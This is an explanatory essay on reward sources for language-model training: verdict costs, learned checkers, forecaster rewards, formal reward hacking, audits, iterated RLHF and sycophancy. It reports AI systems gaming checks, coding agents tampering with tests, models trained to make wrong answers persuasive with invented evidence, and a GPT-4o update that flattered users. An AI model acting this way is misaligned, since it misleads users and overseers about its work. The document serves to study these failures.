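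A program can measure things related to maintainability, such as the number of lines changed or the amount of duplicated code, and many software projects run such checks. But the length of a patch is not a reliable guide to how clear it is. One more test would catch the stale-copy patch, whereas no similar test exists for whether a colleague will understand the code.

Pan and colleagues point out that reward models usually return a single number, which doesn't show which quality led to the score. Models that score reasoning step by step can also give later steps high scores when an early step was wrong, because they judge each step separately.

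### What a verdict costs

Reinforcement learning needs many verdicts, so a source that can judge a task may still be too expensive or too slow to train on. The experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) were small by current standards, yet each run used 60 rounds of 1,024 answers, or 61,440 verdicts. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that pace, one person would need 51 to 85 hours without a break to give that many verdicts, and a page of text or code takes far longer to judge than a clip.

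A reward model does the same work with little extra training time. Two of Yin and colleagues' runs used the same maths problems in the same order and differed only in the source of reward. Training on eight GPUs took 2.6 hours with a program that matched answers and 3.0 hours with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The difference of 24 minutes comes to about 0.02 seconds per verdict, and longer answers may account for some of the extra time.

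Automated checks are a cheap source of training signal only when each check is cheap to run. In Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, the outputs are proposals for training a small language model better, such as a different learning rate schedule. A proposal can be judged directly by training the small model with the change and measuring the result. For a model of 486 million parameters, that takes about 45 GPU-hours, or $640 at the paper's prices. A modest reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 such measurements, which Lin and colleagues estimate would cost more than $16 million. Hardly anyone could afford to train that way, even though the task is perfectly verifiable, so they used a language model to forecast the results for less than a dollar each.

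Delay has a similar effect. A day of ordinary use would expose the stale-copy patch, but waiting for this would make a training round last a day. The problems caused by unmaintainable code may take months to appear.

| Source | Breadth | Depth | Cost per verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Any task the rater understands | Whatever the rater notices in the time available | Three to five seconds of work for a pair of short clips in Christiano and colleagues' study; more for text or code | Seconds to minutes for a paid rater; sometimes days for a user, and most users give no clear verdict |
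| Reward model | Prompts similar to those in its training comparisons | Whatever influenced the raters, reduced to one number | About 0.02 seconds on eight GPUs, from Yin and colleagues' timings, after the cost of collecting comparisons | Almost none |
| AI feedback | Any task for which someone can write instructions | The listed criteria, so far as the judge receives the relevant material | Under a dollar for a long forecast in Lin and colleagues' experiment; rubrics can need a decision for every criterion | Seconds to minutes |
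| Program | Tasks with a result that a program can check | Only what the check measures | Almost nothing to match an answer; about $200 on average for a training run in Lin and colleagues' experiment | Under a second to many hours |

### Learned checkers and rubrics

Programs give consistent results and, for many tasks, use few resources, so researchers keep trying to use them for more tasks. Each attempt raises the question of whether the result still comes from running a check or has become a model's judgment. The difference matters most when an output is wrong in a new way. Running the code exposes a new kind of fault if the tests exercise the faulty part, while a model that learned from past examples may miss it.

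Answer matching can fail when a correct answer differs in form from the reference, because a program may not recognise that two expressions are equal, or that a list in a different order is the same set. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, collected 750 answers by three models to 250 maths problems that are awkward to check, and ran several checkers on them. Some were sets of rules, and one was a language model trained to compare an answer with a reference. The team also used a maths reward model as a checker, counting every answer above a chosen score as right.

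| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right, for a policy right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules | 10.1% | 0.3% | 89% |
| Best rules | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Learned checker | 49.5% | 6.3% | 66% |
| Reward model, low bar | 91.7% | 46.4% | 33% |
| Reward model, high bar | 62.4% | 18.1% | 46% |

The last column follows from the two before it. The strictest rules rejected nine in ten correct answers, while a better-written set accepted two thirds of the correct answers and no wrong ones. Some apparent limits of verifiers therefore come from incomplete programming of the rules. On these problems, the learned checker accepted fewer correct answers than the best rules and more wrong ones.

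Learned checkers are more useful outside maths. Yin and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter checker on web questions. Most were scientific or technical, and some came from business, economics and history, where the right answer may be a phrase that people can word in many ways. The checker compares the policy's final answer with the reference and returns 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it finds no final answer.

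This learned judge only compares the final answer with a reference, so a policy gains nothing by making its reasoning more persuasive. It requires that someone already know the answer and that the answer be short enough to compare, so it cannot judge responses to a request such as planning a seventieth birthday party.

Rubrics extend coverage to open questions. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics that break an open medical or scientific question into a list of yes-or-no decisions, much like a test suite. A program could make some of these decisions, such as whether an answer gives the right dose. Deciding whether it explains the risks in words that a worried patient would follow requires a reader. In training, that reader is a language model, and *ClinConsensus* found that language models' verdicts on such criteria do not always match a physician's. Scoring with this kind of rubric therefore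 relies on a learned judge with a checklist. The checklist makes the judgment more detailed wherever somebody thought to write a criterion, but a policy can also learn to satisfy the judge without meeting the criterion.

### Forecasts in place of experiments

A research world model is a language model that predicts the result of an experiment without running it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026) tested such models on more than 2,600 records of real experiments that had used over 171,000 GPU-hours. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and real results by 0.27 on previously unseen changes. Across 13 language models, this knowledge could help more than switching to another model or letting the same one reason for longer. When the forecasts were used to choose a fixed number of experiments to run, the best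 improvement found was 15.8% larger than without that knowledge.

Lin and colleagues, some of whom work in the same Amazon group, turned such forecasts into a reward. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the forecaster without further training, and put the results of 100 real training runs in its prompt. It predicted how much each new proposal would improve a small model, and they trained the policy, Qwen3.8-27B, on these predictions. At three points they paused training, ran the current proposals that the forecaster rated highest, and added the true results to its prompt, bringing the total to 200 real runs. In the last 56 of 96 training steps, the forecaster judged more than 14,000 proposals. This cost $11,800, including 69 real runs, or about 82 cents a proposal.

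The team then tested the trained policy with real runs on tasks it had not been trained on. For ordinary language models, its proposals reduced the error by an average of 17 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with about 6 for GPT-6 Sol, even with 300 real results in GPT-6 Sol's prompt. But 39% of the policy's proposals made the small model worse, and on one of the four model families its proposals were harmful on average.

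The pauses for real runs were essential. The team also trained a policy against a forecaster that kept only its first 100 results. This forecaster ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly at step 16 but only 37% by step 128, which is worse than chance. For one change to the training algorithm, it forecast a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on the paper's scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. By step 64, that change made up 79% of the policy's proposals for the family of models concerned. With fresh results in the prompt, the share was 8%.

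Lin and colleagues title their account of the forecaster "Research World Model as the Verifier", but they call it a reward model in the abstract. That name is better because the real training run is the verifier. They tested 200 proposals with real training runs, and the forecaster extended those results to thousands of others by analogy. This is a sensible way to extend a compute-intensive check, but the forecaster's predictions are only as reliable as a learned judge's.

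### A verifier and a reward model together

Verifiers also give a policy nothing to learn from when every answer in a group fails, as can happen on hard problems, even if they judge each answer correctly. A reward model could still distinguish a near miss from nonsense. But simply adding the verifier and reward model scores tends to work poorly, as it did in *Tulu 3*, and Tao and colleagues found that a naive combination made their training unstable.

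Their alternative lets the verifier sort the answers into passes and failures and uses the reward model only to rank answers within each group. In its simplest form, the reward is

r = v + w · (2s − 1)

where v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The number s is the reward model's score, rescaled so that the best answer in each group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The width w sets how much the ranking counts. With w at 0.1, failures score between −0.1 and 0.1 and passes between 0.9 and 1.1, so a failure can never overtake a pass. The method also gives more weight, up to double, to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

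On problems with answers that are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained on the verifier alone and 54.6 on the reward model alone. An AI judge graded these answers because no program could do so reliably.

The scheme is only as good as the reward model's ranking of answers that pass the tests. On the sales report page, both patches pass, but the reward model scores the stale copy higher, so with w at 0.1 the stale copy gets 1.1 and the query patch 0.9. Under Lambert's formula with β at 0.05, that gap multiplies the stale copy's odds by about 55. Its share after training would be 99%, compared with just over 62% when the tests were the only source. In maths, where Tao and colleagues worked, a reward model's preferences probably match correctness more closely.

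### Abilities outside the covered area

If training on checkable tasks improved everything else, the narrow coverage of checkers would matter much less. Studies had trouble measuring this because training with a checker usually differs from training with a reward model in both the prompts and the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without assistant training, and gave each run 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm. The prompts were competition maths, web questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from a checker or from a reward model that was not given a reference answer.

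| Prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Rules | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Learned checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
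| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The maths and code columns give the percentage of problems solved. The chat columns show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. Maths and code improved by similar amounts in every run. The policy trained only on chat requests did nearly as well in maths as the one trained on maths with a verifier. It also made fewer reasoning errors than before, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain. On the hardest competition problems, the policy trained with the verifier did slightly better, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

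Training on maths with a verifier raised chat scores a lot, but they then levelled off far below those of the policy trained on chat. More verifiable data didn't close the gap. An earlier model trained with the same learned checker on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the maths run. The order of training also mattered. When maths training with a verifier followed chat training, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although the Arena-Hard score barely changed.

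It is uncertain how far this carries over to the strongest models. The maths score reached 76.4 after 1,000 chat prompts and rose little afterwards, which suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the base model already had. Long training on verifiable tasks might build new abilities, which might transfer less. The chat scores also came from an AI judge, which may favour the same kinds of responses as the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the policies in the same order but scored them much lower, giving the chat policy 21.9 and the maths policy 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2.

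Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the strongest models show "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point to an experiment in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgement to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

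These results show a gap, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require following both kinds of task over several generations of models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the length of task models should complete at an 80% success rate, based on benchmarks, is 33 times what OpenAI measures in its own research work and 41 times what Google measures. He also estimates that this gap is widening. But he compares benchmarks with office work, much of which is programming that tests can partly check.

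OpenAI's own figures, from *Research acceleration* (2026), are partly evidence to the contrary, because they show that abilities on messy real work are improving quickly too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied in a way that checkability doesn't obviously explain. Agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, which can take a good deal of judgement, but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves finished models to users, which engineers can test for speed and correct output.

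## Exploitability: what training does to a signal's errors

Suppose two checkers each pass 5% of a model's wrong answers before training. Checker A runs on an unreliable machine that occasionally reports a pass at random. Checker B passes the wrong answers that end with the words "all tests pass". During training, A's rate stays near 5%, because the model can't learn to cause random mistakes. With B, the model learns to add the phrase, and soon every wrong answer passes.

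B is far more exploitable than A because B's errors grow under training. A source can also be unfaithful without being very exploitable. For example, tests that require a function name the task never mentioned reject many good patches, but if they accept no bad ones, the policy cannot earn undeserved reward.

### Hackable rewards

The economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

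J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the training signal and J₂ is what the person wanted, moving from π to π′ raises the reward and makes the result worse.

In their example, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms and cares about each equally, but the reward counts only the attic. A policy that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns a reward of 0 and is worth 2 to the person. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1. Switching to the attic policy therefore raises the reward but leaves the house dirtier.

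If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, and every policy either always or never cleans a given room, no policy can earn more reward than another while being worth less. Ignoring the kitchen lowers a policy's worth by at most 1, and any gain in reward raises it by at least 1. This guarantee fails when policies can be random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9, while one that always cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1.

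Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if a switch from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. Language models draw their words at random, so practically any signal that differs from the intent is hackable, and the definition is of little use for comparing sources. As Skalse and colleagues point out, it also doesn't predict what training will do, because training may never make the harmful switch.

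*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and asks for a threshold of true performance below which reward hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition in symbols. It starts with a signal that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, such as the model before training. The signal is hackable if

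J(π*) < J(π₀)

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the reference policy and π* is the policy that scores highest on the signal. This describes a source that is informative about ordinary outputs, yet leaves the model worse than before if training pursues it to the end.

### Reward that rises while correctness falls

Neither definition explains how training gets from one policy to the other. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains this for a programmatic verifier that gives 1 or 0. The paper sorts a policy's outputs into correct outputs, accepted errors (called hacks) and rejected outputs. The acceptance rate p is the share of all outputs that pass. The hacked share q is the share of passing outputs that are errors, so the share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q).

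The average reward equals p, so a developer watching the reward sees only p. Suppose it rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%:

| Share of all outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (p) | 50% | 80% |
| Correct, p(1 − q) | 45% | 40% |
| Accepted errors, pq | 5% | 40% |
| Rejected | 50% | 20% |

The reward chart shows a large improvement, but the model is right less often than before. In this example, the model gets worse only if the hacked share q ends above about 44%. If q had risen only to 30%, the share of correct outputs would have increased to 56%.

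Moya and colleagues express this as a comparison of rates. Correctness falls at any moment when

p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass. If p and q both rise steadily in the example, correctness rises from 45% to 46% over the first 29% of the run and then declines, so early progress is weak evidence that later progress is real.

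Two mechanisms determine whether q grows. Each group of outputs has a direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes that group more likely fastest, in proportion to its current probability. Call these directions s_C for correct outputs, s_E for accepted errors and s_R for rejected outputs. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q ‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the term with q hack bias. Accepted errors earn reward too, so they pull on the parameters in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. This pull is never negative. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when whatever distinguishes correct outputs from rejected ones is even more pronounced in the accepted errors than in the correct outputs. On the sales report page, patches that fail the timing test are slow, the query patch is fast and the stale-copy patch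 is faster still, so learning to write faster pages could favour the stale copy. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it protects the policy against the errors.

In a small simulation with exact probabilities, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times q. With q at 10%, their sum was −0.6, and both reward and correctness rose throughout. With q at 30%, the sum was +0.2, and correctness rose for a while and then fell. With q at 50%, the sum was +1, and correctness fell from the start. Moya and colleagues then held q at 30% and changed only the rejected answers so that leakage became −3, and correctness no longer fell. The mistakes a verifier catches therefore affect whether the ones it misses spread.

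The ratio of stale copies to query patches after training depends heavily on the recipe. Under Lambert's formula, which includes the KL penalty, it stayed at five to three. Without the penalty, the reward gives no reason to keep that ratio. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three groups, and the larger accepted group grows relative to the smaller one. For a policy that starts with eight failures, five stale copies and three query patches in every sixteen outputs, their equations imply that the share of query patches rises from 19% to about 25%, when 82% of patches pass, then falls below 18% by the time 98% pass.

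### What the training record cannot reveal

It would help if developers could detect this from training records. Suppose three companies ask the agent to make the page load faster, and all use the same two tests. The first needs live totals, so the stale copy is an error there. The second wants the figures to stay fixed for a day, so that everyone in a meeting works from the same numbers, which makes the query patch an error. The third has no preference, so neither is an error.

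If training starts from the same model and makes the same random draws, it proceeds identically at all three companies, because the tests return the same results, which lead to the same updates and the same next patches. A monitor that sees every prompt, patch, test result, parameter and gradient must therefore reach the same conclusion at each company, and that conclusion will be wrong for at least one.

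Moya and colleagues prove three results by this kind of argument. No monitor that uses only the training record can tell a run with accepted errors from a run without them. Even with the information that errors exist, such a monitor can't guarantee the right label for any accepted output. And no automatic adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without reducing correct outputs, because an adjustment that suppresses stale copies helps the first company and harms the second. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help. A KL penalty limits how far the share of errors can move, but it doesn't determine whether that share rises or falls.

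These results rule out guarantees that hold regardless of what the person wanted, but monitoring can still help by adding information about correctness from outside the verifier. An engineer who knows what sales reports are for can read the code, see the 24-hour copy and object. The Qwen Team's monitor reviews how a coding agent obtained its result, which also adds information that the pass-or-fail verdicts don't contain.

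The analysis assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output, although audits have found many test suites that reject good patches. If the verifier also rejects some correct outputs, correctness can fall even while accepted errors decrease. The analysis also treats training as a gradient flow, which moves smoothly in the direction that increases average reward fastest, with no sampling noise or KL penalty. The growth conditions depend on these assumptions, but the impossibility results require only that the verdicts, and therefore the updates, be the same whatever the person wanted.

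### Correcting the policy with audits

If the missing information must come from outside, the practical question is how much of it training needs. An audit, in the terms of Moya and colleagues, reveals whether one accepted output is really correct. The obvious correction adds a push to each update that makes the audited errors less likely. Correct outputs often resemble the errors, though, so the push can suppress both. Their projected audit correction first removes the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate:

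update = g − λ · (h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g)

Here g is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, h is the direction that makes audited errors more likely, and λ sets the strength of the correction. What remains can only move probability between accepted errors and correct outputs, so correct outputs gain whatever the errors lose. The correction works if the audits cover the errors well enough and λ is large enough to outweigh the pressure from the reward.

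The test used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace six digits according to a table and write out the resulting twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted the wrong answer if the model copied the hint. Each run lasted 20 rounds, with 16 answers a round.

| | Accepted | Correct |
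|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier reward alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 labels per run. The labels mattered more than the projection. The simpler correction without the projection ended slightly higher than the projected version, at 98.4% correct with full audits and 96.1% with quarter audits. The projected version improved faster, reaching 85% after five rounds compared with 66% for the simpler one.

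The experiment shows that outside labels can reverse the decline, but the setting was easy because the labels were exact, there was only one trick, and the model had already learned it from demonstrations. In a run with 61,440 verdicts, like those of Yin and colleagues, auditing a quarter of accepted answers could take up to about 15,000 labels. If the answers were software patches, an engineer might have to review each one closely, and would sometimes be wrong.

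### Errors within the policy's reach

Training can amplify an accepted error only if one exists. When a proof checker works from a statement that captures exactly what the person meant, q stays at zero however long training lasts. Most sources accept some errors, so it matters which ones the policy can find.

A policy learns only from outputs it produces. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular error that the signal accepts, a run of 61,440 answers has about a 6% chance of containing that error at all. At one in a thousand, the error would appear about 61 times, and each appearance could make the next more likely. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that their own definition counts every pair of policies equally, although training is unlikely to come across elaborate behaviour by accident.

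A stronger model may easily exploit an error that a weaker one can't, and the exploitation can begin suddenly. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, the true reward rose along with the training reward, then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. In one of these studies, researchers wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and the trained policies exploited five of them. Results with a weak policy therefore can't establish that a source is safe for a strong one. Tools add more ways to exploit a signal, since an agent that can edit files may be able to change the tests.

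### Fixed judges and judges that change

A test suite or a trained reward model gives a trick the same verdict however often it appears, but a human rater who sees the trick often enough may notice it and stop rewarding it. Developers can give a reward model some of this ability by collecting new human verdicts on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeated rounds of new comparisons and retraining help. They used small language models, with a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could compare the score that the policy trained on with the "true" one. With a single round of feedback, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most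 of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy each time from the original model. Policies that continued from a badly over-optimised version often failed to recover.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), best known for showing that true quality rises and then falls under a fixed reward model, had predicted that gains would shrink in this way. Under its simplifying assumptions, the benefit of retraining grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

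Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy determines which outputs the reward model learns from next. If the policy concentrates on a type of output that the reward model overrates, the new training data consist mostly of that type, and retraining can reinforce the mistake. Ordinary training ignores this influence because it treats the reward model as fixed during each round. In their simulation, the policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted, and a larger one helped considerably.

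Their remedy adjusts each answer's reward by an estimate of how retraining the reward model on that answer would change its score. If the score would drop, the reward model had probably overrated the answer, so the policy gets a smaller reward. They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B, using another model in place of human raters. A version that used the substitute rater's true preferences beat ordinary retraining in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner. A version that estimated the errors from changes in the reward model's own scores won only 55%, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties. The correction worked better with outside information about which answers were good, which fits the argument about audits.

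The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model trained on only the latest 50 examples and the policy was never reset. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the old data and restarting the policy, and they had similar trouble when they continued from the previous policy. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy and its evaluator often settle on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. That may be too pessimistic about retraining in general, but the risk is real when the new verdicts miss the same things as the old ones. If raters keep comparing the two sales pages side by side for a few minutes, another thousand comparisons will only make the reward model more confident in the stale copy. By contrast, Lin and colleagues'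 forecaster stayed useful because its new information came from real training runs.

### Two properties out of three

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team claims that existing sources of training signal generally have only two of three desirable properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable signal produces verdicts cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the person's intent the signal reflects, so it includes part of what coverage measures. A robust signal's verdicts remain reliable on unusual inputs and under pressure from an improving policy, so robustness is roughly the opposite of exploitability.

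| Source | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of the intent | Relatively |
| Language models as judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit them |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

This hypothesis is useful, but the properties are matters of degree and some of the entries are doubtful. The Qwen Team's judges agreed with people on fewer than half of single comparisons between web pages, so it is hard to call them faithful without qualification. The team also reports that stronger coding agents look up published fixes and tamper with tests, so how robust tests are depends on what else the agent can do. The entry for experts is the hardest to check, because their time is too expensive to train a policy against their verdicts for long. If the claim is right, training should increase accepted errors quickly with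 AI judges, more slowly with well-protected tests, and hardly at all with attentive experts.

The Qwen Team goes further and concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier. There are two problems with a fixed verifier. If it accepts some wrong answers, it can mislead a strong policy, and even a perfect verifier eventually stops providing a useful training signal, because every answer passes. Developers can address the second problem by setting harder tasks and keeping the same verifier, but that doesn't stop the verifier from accepting wrong answers.

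## Live human raters and users under training pressure

Under the Qwen Team's hypothesis, review by human experts is both faithful and robust. But most people whose verdicts are used in training lack expertise or time. Contractors may get a few minutes per output, and users are busy with their own work. A policy trained on these verdicts can raise its reward by being right more often or by being more convincing, and the algorithm treats both the same way.

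### What a verdict rests on

Checking an answer usually takes longer than reading it, so people short of time rely on what they can see at a glance. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Citations are also visible at a glance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced unless someone checks, and that the pipelines that collect preferences skip this expensive step.

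A policy can add a reference, a firm tone or agreement with the user's opinion to any answer, right or wrong. To see what this does to approval, let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval rate = c · t + (1 − c) · f

A policy gains less approval by being correct when raters are worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 55%. If the policy learns a more convincing style and raters start approving 65% of the wrong answers, overall approval rises to 67.5% with no improvement in accuracy. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the policy would have to be correct about 92% of the time. With careful raters, who approve 95%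 of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, accuracy would have to rise by only 14 points to produce the same 12.5-point increase.

### Answers that convince without being right

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

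The team used no live human verdicts in the reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models. One was trained on 8,525 earlier human judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of question, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team used a rule that imitated human evaluators. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

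The team hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The outputs covered 250 questions per task and came from the models before and after reinforcement learning. Both groups judged them without knowing which model had produced each one, and earned more for correct verdicts.

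| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

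Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong answers were. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models on reading and spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs on programming (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

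According to the evaluators' written explanations, a wrong argument before training might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator gave made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after training, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators easily spotted the mistake because the program was clearly structured.

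The team also ran the same training with correctness itself as the reward, and had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the arguments did not become more persuasive, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better predictor of whether a program worked. A developer who compared these runs by human approval would probably have picked a model that had become more persuasive over one that had become more accurate.

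### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

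Under these conditions the policy had little chance to raise its reward by answering correctly, because c in the formula stayed at about a half and a reward model without the passage could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. It could raise its reward only by writing better-sounding arguments. In the replication, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, while its reward kept rising.

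Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer model with a longer context window and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study. The code for the programming task cut about 30% of the problem descriptions short and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

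That version includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that many companies cut inputs to save computing power and that real raters can't check long documents in a few minutes either, so withholding the passage from the reward model imitated real supervision. This is a reasonable defence of withholding it from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the passage too. The experiment still shows that training against a stand-in for human judgement can make wrong answers more convincing to real people. It is much weaker evidence that standard RLHF does so when the policy could succeed by answering correctly. The effect is likely to be worst on tasks that are too hard for the policy and too long for the rater to check.

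### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed product involves sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

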